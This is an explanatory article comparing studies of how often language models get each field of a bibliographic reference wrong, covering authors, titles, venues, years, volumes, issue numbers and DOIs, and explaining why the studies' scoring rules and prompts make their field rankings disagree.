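# Which parts of a bibliographic reference language models get wrong: authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs

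## What a reference contains and how a language model writes one

A bibliographic reference is a short, structured description of a published work that tells readers which work a writer relied on and how to find it. Its fields are the author list, the title, the venue (the journal, conference or preprint server where the work appeared), the year and a few numbers, such as the volume. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write references on request or as part of a longer text, and they make mistakes. Sometimes the work does not exist, but often it does and the model has left out a co-author or given the wrong volume. Models get some fields wrong much more often than others, and researchers disagree about which field has the most errors.

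One reference will serve as the example throughout:

> Walters, W. H., & Wilder, E. I. (2023). Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations ...

The article, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), is itself an early study of the problem. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write 84 short papers on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references in them.

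### The fields and who assigns them

The authors decide who is on the author list and in what order. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, leaves both decisions to the people who did the work and tells editors not to arbitrate. The list shows readers who gets the credit and who is responsible for the content. In the APA style of the example, the first author's surname also determines the entry's place in the alphabetical reference list, as Harvard's *Reference List Format* explains.

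Authors normally write the title too. Walters and Wilder point out that a title works as a search string and a unique identifier, so replacing one of its words with a synonym, which is harmless in ordinary prose, damages the reference even when the synonym is the better word.

The publisher owns the venue's name, and a paper carries that name because its authors submitted it there and the editors accepted it. Readers use the name to find the paper and, rightly or wrongly, to judge it. The publisher also sets the year, although a paper can have separate dates for the preprint, the final version online and official publication. The example came out on 7 September 2023. Walters and Wilder suspect that these multiple dates explain part of ChatGPT's trouble with dates, and they note that Google Scholar has had similar problems.

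Volume, issue and page numbers locate a work inside its venue, as Daemen University's *Reference List* describes them. They come from print, where a volume usually collected a year's issues and page numbers continued from one issue to the next. *Scientific Reports* instead gives each article a number, here 14045, which citations of the article present in different ways. The reference list in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives it as "p. 14045", as though it were a page. A page from iSchools, an association of information schools, adds an issue number, "no. 1", that the other versions leave out. Readers could still find the paper from either version, but models learn from text like this, and anyone writing a program to compare a model's output with a stored record has to decide which variants to accept.

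The DOI, or digital object identifier, is a registered string that leads to a record of one work. Readers paste it into a resolver to reach the article. The publisher makes up the second half of the DOI, called the suffix. In *Constructing your DOIs*, Crossref, a DOI registration agency, advises its member publishers to keep suffixes opaque, with no dates, page numbers or journal initials, because a DOI is permanent and cannot be corrected later. mEDRA, another registration agency, calls the DOI a "dumb number" from which nothing should be inferred. Biomedical references may also carry a PMID, a serial number from the PubMed database.

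### Fields that give each other away

Some of these fields can be worked out wholly or partly from the others. For example, a second article from the same journal and year, by Wiesmann and Võ (2023), is article 5912 in volume 13, and its DOI is 10.1038/s41598-023-32385-y.

| Field | Value in the example | What the other fields reveal about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | Walters; Wilder | Nothing certain; the topic makes some names likelier |
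| Title | Fabrication and errors in… | Nothing certain; the topic suggests some of the words |
| Venue | *Scientific Reports* | The DOI contains a code for the journal |
| Year | 2023 | Follows from journal and volume |
| Volume | 13 | Follows from journal and year |
| Article number | 14045 | Almost nothing |
| DOI | 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 | Journal and year suggest everything before the last group of characters |

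*Scientific Reports* has published one volume a year since 2011, so anyone who knows this can work out the volume number by subtracting 2010 from the year. No such rule gives the article number, 14045, or the 41032 in the DOI. Crossref's advice and mEDRA's warning both apply to the whole suffix, but this publisher has followed the advice only partly, so a reader or a model can guess the first part of the suffix but not the rest.

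Small errors also matter more in some fields of a reference than in others. A search engine will still find a paper from a title with one wrong word, but an article number that is off by one belongs to a different article.

### One token at a time

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. Course notes from Calvin University describe each step as a prediction of the next token from everything before it, and Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, adds the other half of the loop: each new token joins the text from which the model predicts the one after. For a reference made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability that the model writes exactly that reference is a product:

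P(reference | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If someone asks a language model for a paper on how often ChatGPT invents references, in APA style, the model has to write a surname before any of the title, because the format puts authors first. If that surname is "Walters", and the training text contained the reference to Walters and Wilder's 2023 paper often enough, then "Wilder", "2023" and the words of the title all become likely continuations. If the surname is a common one not linked to such a paper, the model still has to add a year and a title, and it will write ones that fit the name and the topic.

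A model uses each field it has written as evidence for the next, whether or not that field is correct. If it had written 2022 in the example and had learned the journal's numbering well, it would go on to write volume 12. The reference would then have two errors, the second correctly inferred from the first. A model that drafts and checks a reference before answering may catch this. But it also writes its drafts from left to right, and without an outside record it can only check one recollection against another.

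There is little evidence that the order of the fields affects accuracy, though one would expect it to. Chen and colleagues asked nine models for references in eight citation styles and found no significant difference between styles for any field. The largest gap in error rate between two styles was under four percentage points. This is good evidence that formatting conventions don't affect accuracy, but weaker evidence about order, because every answer had to fit the same template with slots for title, authors, venue, year and DOI.

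### Filling a field without knowing its content

Training text contains an enormous number of references, and their form is far more regular than their content. For example, a number follows "*Scientific Reports*, 13,", and five digits, a hyphen and one more character follow "10.1038/s41598-023-". A model can learn these patterns entirely from references to other papers, and they are enough for it to produce text of the right form in the right place.

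If the model has stored the digits, one continuation gets most of the probability. If it has not, the probability spreads over many digit strings, and the model still writes one, which has a one in tens of thousands chance of being correct. The two cases look the same on the page. Some models leave the field out instead, but nothing in next-token prediction itself forces a model to omit digits it has not stored.

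In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to reconstruct the records of 50 publications in Dimensions, a bibliographic database. It gave 12 DOIs, all wrong. It did much better on publication type, with 35 of 50 right, and it usually got the year right, although only 15 of its full dates were correct. According to the study, the DOI result suggests that the model was generating plausible identifiers rather than retrieving them. That is probably correct, but the score alone does not rule out that some of the 12 were real DOIs belonging to other papers.

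In the larger set of papers that Walters and Wilder collected, correct formatting was also no sign that a reference was real. Every reference was in APA format, and the invented ones had the same kinds of small formatting errors as the real ones, mostly in the capitalization of titles. Only 2% of the invented journal articles named an invented journal. GPT-3.5 attached links to 18% of its invented works and 5% of the real ones.

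Errors in different fields may leave different traces in a model's internal activations. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to tell correct fields from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on a different field. In this model, then, a signal that distinguishes a wrong author list from a right one is almost useless for spotting a wrong year. The probes may be detecting something that merely correlates with errors, such as how famous the paper is, and the test covered only computer science topics. Even so, the results are a reason to examine each field of a reference separately.

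OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains why models invent things by distinguishing patterns from arbitrary facts. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows rules, but a pet's birthday is arbitrary, so a model that has rarely or never seen it can only guess. Walters and Wilder doubted that prediction could fully explain ChatGPT's references, because a pure predictor ought to get every reference wrong. They wondered whether ChatGPT also recognizes some text as bibliographic and copies it exactly. That extra mechanism looks unnecessary, because a string that appears often enough in training becomes the most probable continuation, and the model then reproduces it exactly by prediction alone.

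### Fabricated and misdescribed references

A fabricated reference matches no existing work, while a misdescribed reference points to a real work but has at least one field wrong. A model that credits the running example to *PLOS ONE* has misdescribed it. A model that attributes a nonexistent *Scientific Reports* article to Walters and Wilder has fabricated a reference, even though the authors and the journal are real.

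Separating fabricated references from real ones with errors requires deciding which fields establish that a work is real. Walters and Wilder required a match or near-match on both title and authors, so they counted a wrong journal as an error in a real reference. They searched Google Scholar, Scopus, WorldCat, publishers' sites and other places, and before giving up on a work they checked the journal volume or issue where it should have been. This matching rule is sensible, but it lowers the counts of title and author errors, because a reference with a badly garbled title or author list is counted as a fabrication instead. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment with the later model GPT-4o, also counts field errors only among references to real works.

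Other researchers classify errors differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education papers, found 225 whose titles matched a real work but whose author fields contained errors. Most were missing one or more authors, sometimes from the middle of the list, a mistake that human authors also make. The audit's taxonomy labels these references "hallucinated", but Walters and Wilder would have called most of them real references with minor errors. The records that studies use to check references can also be wrong. The audit found 229 cases where the publisher's own reference data disagreed with the reference printed in the paper, for instance because the data had lost an "et al." that the PDF had.

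Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, sort wrong values in individual fields into four groups. For the running example, an empty DOI field would be *missing*, and an author list with only Walters on it would be *partially correct*. A DOI that nobody registered would be *fabricated*, a term that in this scheme describes one field and not the whole reference. The DOI of Wiesmann and Võ's article would be *substituted*, because it resolves to the wrong paper. Checking only whether a DOI resolves would therefore miss this error.

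### Memory and search

A model that recalls a reference from memory has only the prompt and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to work from. Chen and colleagues tested nine models under this condition. They asked each model for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time on 50 computer science topics, which came to 108,000 references in total. The requests were open-ended, so the model chose the works as well as describing them.

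With web search switched on, software runs a query and puts the text it finds into the model's context. The model still writes the reference token by token, but it can now copy details such as an article number if the retrieved page includes them. The page may omit the issue number, describe the preprint instead of the journal version, or concern a different paper.

Rao and Callison-Burch studied this condition by testing GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers. Each prompt was a known-item request. It gave one paper's title and authors (only the first author and "et al." if there were three or more) and asked for the entry in BibTeX, a file format with a named slot for each field. The model could copy the title and first author from the prompt, while Chen's models had to supply both. That difference alone could change which field has the highest error rate.

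A model with access to search does not always use it. GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of the most-cited papers and wrote those entries from memory, so a test of a model with search can include some recall. A program can also write the reference instead of the model, using an identifier to fetch the stored record from a database and copying its fields. The model generates none of these fields, so any remaining errors come from the record or from a wrong identifier.

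## How often each field is wrong, and why studies disagree

In most tests, language models most often get a number or identifier wrong, such as the DOI, PMID or page range. The tests agree on little else: ChatGPT misstated the title in 0.3% of references in one test and 31% in another. Author error rates are between 3% and 16% in the tests compared below, but *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the author list wrong in almost half of the references scored for that field. Models changed considerably between 2023 and 2026, but much of the variation comes from which references the researchers counted and what they accepted as correct.

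### Early tests of ChatGPT

Walters and Wilder asked the models for papers of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources, so the models chose what to cite. GPT-3.5 produced 222 references, 55% of them fabricated, and GPT-4 produced 414, 18% of them fabricated. Walters and Wilder counted field errors only in the references to real works, 101 from GPT-3.5 and 340 from GPT-4. GPT-3.5 got the volume, issue or page numbers wrong in 34% of the real articles and chapters, and GPT-4 in 13%. The year was wrong in 22% of all the real works for GPT-3.5 and 16% for GPT-4, which made it GPT-4's worst field. Wrong author names fell from 14% with GPT-3.5 to 6% with GPT-4, and wrong titles from 6% to 3%. Most of these errors were minor, such as giving one author's initials to the next author on the list.

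The volume, issue and pages have a high error rate here partly because the study counts them as a single item, which is wrong if any of the three is wrong. The study has no figure for DOIs, but Walters and Wilder did check links. Few links were attached to real works, and about a third of those did not lead to the cited work.

In *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for references, with links, to recent literature on 12 topics in kidney medicine. Of the 610 references it gave, 378 existed, 192 were fabricated and 40 lacked at least one of the six items the researchers recorded. Among the 378 that existed, the link was wrong in 68% (256 references), the DOI in 54% (206), the journal in 14%, the year in 10%, the author in 3% and the title in 0.3% (one reference). The abstract can be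 read as if these percentages referred to all 610 references, but the paper's counts of wrong links and DOIs match the percentages only if the total is 378. When the link was correct, all the other items were correct too.

In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) used 11 published reviews of trials on the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder. They gave each review's inclusion criteria to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) and asked for randomized studies that met them. The models returned 362 references. The abstract's total of 471 also includes the 109 that the reviews themselves had cited.

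Rao and Callison-Burch cite this study for a DOI accuracy of 16 to 20%, where accuracy is the share of references in which the field is correct. The figure is right, but it comes from only 166 DOIs. GPT-3.5 got 13 of 82 right and GPT-4 got 17 of 84. In the same sets of references, both models got the author list right 87% of the time and the title right 99% of the time. The comparison excludes Bard because 95 of its 104 references were hallucinated by the study's definition.

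### Tests of newer models

ChatGPT-5 also made the most errors in an identifier, the PMID. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from four American guidelines on orthopaedic surgery into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT and asked for supporting references. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references, of which 195 (7.1%) were fabricated. The PMID was wrong in 37.3% of references, the title in 30.7%, the pages in 27.5%, the volume in 25.6%, the journal in 18.9%, the author in 16.2% and the year in 7.2%.

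ChatGPT could search the web during this test, but the researchers neither controlled nor recorded when it did. The figures therefore mix recall and web search in unknown proportions. The researchers also counted any difference from the PubMed record, however small, as an error. Only one student graded each answer, and nobody checked the grades.

Rao and Callison-Burch's test of three models with web search gives the most detailed breakdown by field. They drew 931 papers from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Of these, 393 were highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, 347 had few or no citations, and 191 came out in 2025 or 2026, mostly after the models' knowledge cutoff. Each model wrote one entry per paper, 2,793 in all. A program checked the fields against database records and settled 93.6% of them. A small Google model judged the remaining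 1,472, and a human who rechecked a sample of its judgments agreed with 80% of that sample. Fields that a paper does not have, such as the volume number of a preprint, counted as neither right nor wrong.

The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries had every field right. The entry type (BibTeX's label for the kind of work) and the author were each correct in 91.1% of entries, followed by the year (88.3%), venue (87.6%), volume (83.3%), title (80.6%), pages (77.5%), DOI (75.5%) and issue number (72.0%). The issue number was the weakest field for every model, and Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on all nine fields. The title ranks sixth of nine in Rao and Callison-Burch's own figures, although they write in their discussion that titles are the most accurate field, in agreement with earlier studies.

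### The rankings side by side

The table shows error rates, which for Chelli and colleagues and for Rao and Callison-Burch means 100 minus the accuracy they report.

| Test | Model | Request | References counted | Matching rule | Share wrong, worst field first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | Open-ended, 42 topics | 101 real ones out of 222 | Title and authors must roughly match a real work; formatting ignored | Volume, issue or pages 34%; year 22%; authors 14%; journal 14%; publisher 9%; title 6% |
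| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | Same | 340 real ones out of 414 | Same | Year 16%; volume, issue or pages 13%; authors 6%; journal 4%; publisher 3%; title 3% |
| Suppadungsuk and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Open-ended, 12 topics | 378 existing ones out of 610 | Fabricated only if every item is false; incomplete references set aside | Link 68%; DOI 54%; journal 14%; year 10%; authors 3%; title 0.3% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Open-ended, within the criteria of 11 reviews | 84 out of 139 | Excluded if two of title, first author and year are wrong | DOI 84%; date and issue 16%; authors 13%; journal 4%; title 1% |
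| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | Same | 85 out of 119 | Same | DOI 80%; authors 13%; date and issue 5%; title 1%; journal 0% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, search available | Open-ended, 70 clinical questions | All 2,736 | Any difference from PubMed is an error | PMID 37%; title 31%; pages 27%; volume 26%; journal 19%; authors 16%; year 7% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with search | Known-item, 931 papers | All 2,793 entries | Match to any recorded version; first author's surname only | Issue 28%; DOI 25%; pages 23%; title 19%; volume 17%; venue 12%; year 12%; author 9%; entry type 9% |

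Each of these studies scored a different set of fields, so each study's ranking covers only the fields it scored. Walters and Wilder did not score DOIs, so they could not have found that DOIs were wrong most often. The same is true of Suppadungsuk and colleagues for page numbers.

The share of fully correct references also depends on which fields a study checks, since each extra field is another chance to find an error. *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2026) checked five fields in 400 references from free chatbots and found 26.5% fully correct. Bernstein and colleagues checked seven fields and found 49.3% fully correct. The study that checked more fields found the higher share, so the choice of model and the kind of request must matter more than the number of fields.

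### Whether fabricated references count

An invented reference has no true title or year to compare with, so researchers can either leave it out or mark every field wrong. When a model invents many references, this choice greatly affects both the error rates and how the fields compare. In Walters and Wilder's GPT-3.5 data, the year was wrong in 22% of the real references and the title in 6%. If the 121 fabricated references counted as errors in every field, the rates would be about 64% for the year and 57% for the title.

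Fabrication is rarer in the ChatGPT-5 test, so the choice matters less. Bernstein and colleagues divide by all 2,736 references, but do not say in their methods section whether they also counted the 195 fabricated ones as errors in each field. If they did, the PMID was wrong in 32% of the real references and the year in 0.1%. If they did not, the figures are 40% and 8%. The fields rank in the same order either way, but the error rate for the year is very uncertain.

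Error rates also depend on how a study defines a fabricated reference. Chelli's rule excludes references with two or more mistakes among the title, first author and year, but never excludes one for a wrong DOI. This lowers the measured error rates for titles and authors but not for DOIs, which exaggerates the difference between them. Still, the rule can't account for most of a gap as wide as 1% against 80%.

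Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, built this kind of rule into a formula. Their program searches two databases for each reference and scores the similarity of the best candidate:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. A reference counts as existing at 0.85 or above, as fabricated below 0.60, and as unresolved in between. A reference to the Walters and Wilder article with the right title, year and journal but two invented authors scores 0.80, so it is unresolved. If only the journal is wrong, the reference scores at least 0.95 and counts as existing. Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to 17,443 references but did not report accuracy by field. Anyone who measured it among the "existing" references would find no wholly invented author lists, because the formula had already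 excluded them.

Topaz and colleagues filtered in the opposite direction, scoring authors only in references whose PMID or DOI led to the right paper. Identifiers could therefore hardly rank as the worst field in their study, and the author list ranked worst instead.

### What the request gives away

Suppadungsuk and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for recent literature on broad topics, while Chelli and colleagues asked it for randomized trials that fitted narrow criteria. The studies used versions from March and July 2023. The model got the DOI wrong in 54% of references on the broad request and 84% on the narrow one, and the authors wrong in 3% and 13%. It probably did better on the broad request because it could choose better-known papers. Rao and Callison-Burch found that accuracy drops for little-cited papers even with search, which fits this explanation, but neither GPT-3.5 study tested it.

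A known-item request removes that freedom, but the prompt has to identify the paper, and any field it uses to do so no longer tests the model's memory. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts gave the title and first author, and their main score for the author field checks only the first author's surname, so a model could get full marks on both fields by copying from the prompt.

The 91.1% for authors and the 80.6% for titles therefore don't measure recall. The author score mostly measures how often a model returned an entry for the right paper, or another by the same first author. The prompt contained the title, yet models got it wrong in almost a fifth of entries. In 13.9% of entries the title was a partial match, and most of these differed from the record only in minor formatting, so the title score depends heavily on how the program compares strings.

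Bernstein and colleagues found that 30.7% of titles were wrong, but their prompts named no papers, so ChatGPT-5 had to supply the titles from memory or from a search. It often shortened them and sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies. The other title figure comes from a different task, so the two shouldn't be averaged or read as a trend.

Rao and Callison-Burch left the year, venue, volume, pages, issue number and DOI out of their prompt, so the models had to find or remember all six. Of these, the models got the year right most often and the issue number least often.

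### First author or whole list

If a model credits the running example to "Walters and Smith", the author field would count as correct under Rao and Callison-Burch's main score. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, a paper on software that detects bad references, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) accept a shortened list such as "Walters et al." but count a dropped or invented co-author as an error. Topaz and colleagues also accept "et al.", as long as every name before it is right and in the right order. Both versions would presumably be wrong under a rule like Bernstein's, which counts any difference from PubMed as an error.

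When Rao and Callison-Burch rescored their own data to require every author's surname, accuracy on the author field fell from about 91% to 79.6%. The field had been tied for most accurate, but under the stricter rule it ranked just below the title, and only the pages, DOI and issue number were less accurate. Not all of the drop reflects real mistakes, because 27% of the entries newly marked wrong differed only in how a name was written, for example in the prefix of an Irish surname or the encoding of an accent.

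### Omitted or wrong

Many studies score a missing DOI the same as a wrong one, although a missing DOI means the reader has to search for the paper and a wrong one may lead to a different paper. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the models left out 10.1% of the fields they should have filled and filled 6.3% incorrectly. The omissions include every field of the 23 entries for which a model returned no usable BibTeX.

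The issue number is last in their ranking mainly because the models left it out of 24.9% of entries. When they included it, it was right about 96% of the time. They left the DOI out of 16.0% of entries, and it was right about 90% of the time when included. So the DOI, when present, is wrong more often than the issue number. Readers need these figures to judge how far to trust a number on the page, but most of the other studies don't supply them.

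Suppadungsuk and colleagues put the 40 incomplete references in a separate category, so their 54% includes only DOIs that were present but wrong. Walters and Wilder treated a wrong publisher as a substantive error and a missing one as a formatting error. In the ChatGPT-5 test, ChatGPT gave some PMIDs that were off by a digit or more and listed others as unavailable. A reference with a missing item could not count as fully correct, but the study does not break the 37.3% down into missing and wrong PMIDs.

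### A DOI that resolves or one that matches

Checking only whether a DOI resolves would miss one that belongs to a different paper, such as Wiesmann and Võ's DOI in a reference to Walters and Wilder. All the DOI error rates in the table come from checking each DOI against the right paper, so they are higher than a count of dead DOIs would be.

The field used to look up a paper also affects the measured error rates. Most checkers find the paper by its title and then check whether the DOI belongs to it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) started from the DOI. In mid-2025, they collected 701 references for eight research projects from ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini, all with web search. For the references that their human experts had not also found, they looked up the DOI and compared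 the title, first author, year and journal in the retrieved record with those the model gave. They tried the link only if the DOI failed, and the title only if both failed.

Under this procedure, a reference to Walters and Wilder with Wiesmann and Võ's DOI has the wrong title and first author, but the right year and journal. A checker who started from the title would find only the DOI wrong. The procedure also makes fabrication hard to detect, because an invented title with a real paper's DOI leads to a record and so counts as a real paper with wrong details. Hell and colleagues report that 3% of references were fabricated and 64% were real papers with at least one wrong field, but some of that 64% may well be fabricated too.

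### Preprint or published version

A paper's preprint and journal versions can differ in venue, year and DOI. If a model gives the preprint's details, it has described a real version of the right work, but a checker who has only the journal's record will mark several fields wrong. Dates can be wrong even when there is no preprint. Walters and Wilder found that for older works, ChatGPT often gave the date the text went online.

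Rao and Callison-Burch accepted a field if it matched any version of the paper in their records, but those records were incomplete. They listed an arXiv preprint for 112 of the 250 quantum computing papers in the original sample but for only 5 of the 247 AI papers, which must be far too few given how routinely AI researchers post preprints. When a human rechecked 76 of the DOI errors from all their experiments, 29 belonged to another version of the right paper. These still count as errors in the 75.5% accuracy figure for DOIs. Only about 8.5% of entries contained a DOI marked wrong, so even if all of those were preprint DOIs for the right papers, accuracy would rise no higher than 84%. The remaining entries omitted the DOI.

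### The same reference counted many times

A model that can cite one paper correctly may cite it repeatedly, which can distort a study's result. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.3, with web search enabled, how to treat open fractures, in which the skin over the broken bone is also broken. ChatGPT divided the treatment into 15 topics, and they asked it for three PubMed references on each. Of the 45 references, 11 (24.4%) were fully accurate, but eight of those 11 were the same review article, cited under eight different topics.

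The 45 references came from 36 distinct sources, and the model described only four of these (11.1%) without error. That is less than half the original figure for fully accurate references. The study covers a single conversation and gives no error rates by field, so it can't show which field's measured accuracy repetition raises most. The prompt also encouraged repetition by requiring three references on every topic, however few the model could find.

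Repetition would distort a field ranking in the same way. If a model often cites one paper with the correct DOI but the wrong pages, each repeat raises the DOI score and lowers the score for pages. In the ChatGPT-5 test, five students asked the same 70 questions, so a paper that ChatGPT cited every time could count five times or more. The 2,736 references may therefore represent far fewer papers. Rao and Callison-Burch asked each model for each paper once, so their figures don't have this problem.

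Some repeated references are worth counting. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of factual recall, asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics. It counts a repeated title once within an answer but again under another topic, because the model is then answering a different question. Hell and colleagues counted a paper twice if a model listed it in two categories, since the year or DOI might differ between the two listings. Counting every reference shows what a user would have received, while counting each source once better estimates how many papers the model can describe correctly.

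### The newest models

As of early December 2026, there was no known field-by-field test of the strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The newest models with published results are a little older. Topaz and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both without search. Hell and colleagues repeated one of their eight literature searches with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 and found no fabricated references or wrong fields. That is a large improvement on the mid-2025 models, but one search is too little evidence to say which fields the newer model would get wrong on a harder topic.

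## Author lists

Author lists cause much of the disagreement about which field models get wrong most often. Topaz et al. and Chen et al. found that models did worst on author lists, but author lists tie for the best field on Rao and Callison-Burch's main score. Unlike a title or a year, an author list contains several facts. To get six authors right, a model has to give all six surnames and their initials in the right order, with no extra names.

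Yuefei Chen, Yihao Quan, Xiaodong Lin and Ruixiang Tang wrote the Chen study. A model could omit Lin, replace Quan with a plausible "Zhang", or add a fifth person who didn't work on the paper. A model working from memory typically makes a worse error, naming Chen correctly and inventing the other names.

### Real papers with invented coauthors

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They asked 26 models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the complete missing reference without searching the web. In 50 of the passages, the original reference was itself a fabrication that the researchers had found in print. The researchers accepted any real paper as an answer and compared each answer with the record of the paper it named.

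Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated references, and in another 1.7% the model declined to answer. In 12.0% the title was real but no identifier led to the paper. The remaining 30.9%, or 7,581 references, had a real title and a PMID or DOI that led to the right paper, and Topaz and colleagues call these verifiable. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%, excluding 103 references that named no individual author. Whether the whole reference was accurate depended mostly on the author list, because when that was right, the journal and year almost always were too.

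The verifiable references are the models' most accurate, since they have both a real title and a working identifier. Where the title was real but the identifier failed, the journal was correct in 67.7% of references and the year in 65.0%. The study gives no author figure for that group, but its author lists are unlikely to be more accurate than those in the verifiable references. Verifiable references with a correct author list make up about 16% of all 24,518 responses.

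Models that are equally good at finding real papers can differ greatly in how well they name the authors:

| Model | Responses that were verifiable | Author list correct, among verifiable references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

The 95% confidence interval for the author score is 68 to 88% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19 to 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These intervals are far apart, so the choice of passages is unlikely to explain the difference in scores.

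The scoring rule might explain some of the difference. Shortened lists can count as correct, so a model that writes one name and "et al." has fewer chances to make a mistake than a model that attempts all eight names. Topaz and colleagues do not report how many names each model listed. If Opus 4.6 shortened its lists more often than Sonnet 4.5, it would score higher without knowing more coauthors.

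### Nine open models

Chen and colleagues counted all 108,000 references that their nine models produced, including the fabricated ones, so their accuracy figures are much lower. Their program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, a bibliographic database, by DOI if it had one and otherwise by title. They then used GPT-5.4-mini, with web search, to review every reference that the database did not fully support. Two experts who rechecked 200 labels agreed with 93% of them. Chen and colleagues do not define a correct author list, so it is hard to tell how much a strict rule contributed to the low scores.

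The table shows the percentage of references with each field correct when the prompt asked for 15 references at a time.

| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | All fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 7.1 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 10.3 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
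| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 9.1 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 6.2 | 20.4 | 31.2 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 10.2 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

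The author list was the least accurate field for every model, and no model got more than 14% of its lists right. It was also the least accurate field when the prompt asked for 5 or 10 references. Author accuracy was higher for shorter requests, ranging from 7.7% to 20.4% at five references. Errors rose sharply between the second and third reference in an answer and then levelled off, probably because the models started with the papers they had learned best. Author error rates were between 86% and 89% in all eight citation styles.

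Fabricated references cannot explain all of the author errors, because the models got titles right much more often than author lists in the same set. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 40.2% of titles and 13.1% of author lists right. Even if every correct author list belonged to a reference with a correct title, only a third of the correctly titled references would have the right authors. The same calculation gives upper limits between 20% and 45% for the nine models, all below the 51.7% that Topaz and colleagues found.

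Chen and colleagues say that every model, at every length of request, does worst on authors, then venue, then title and year about equally. In their own figures, this order does not hold for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B, a model trained to imitate the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It still did worst on authors, but it got the venue right more often than the title at 10 references per prompt (13.8% against 12.7%) and at 15 (12.5% against 10.9%). At 15 references, it also got the year right about twice as often as the title.

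The distilled 32B model was slightly more accurate on authors than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at all three lengths, with 19.8% against 16.0% at five references. This contradicts the study's statement that the distilled model does worse on every field. The study also says that this kind of training harms recall, and the 14B model did lose accuracy on authors, from 7.1% to 3.4% at 15 references.

### One wrong name in six

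Most studies mark an author list right or wrong as a whole, and long lists suffer from this. If a model gets each name right with probability p, and the names are independent, it gets a list of n names right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and six authors:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If a model gets each author's name right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right 81% of the time for two authors, 53% for six and 35% for ten.

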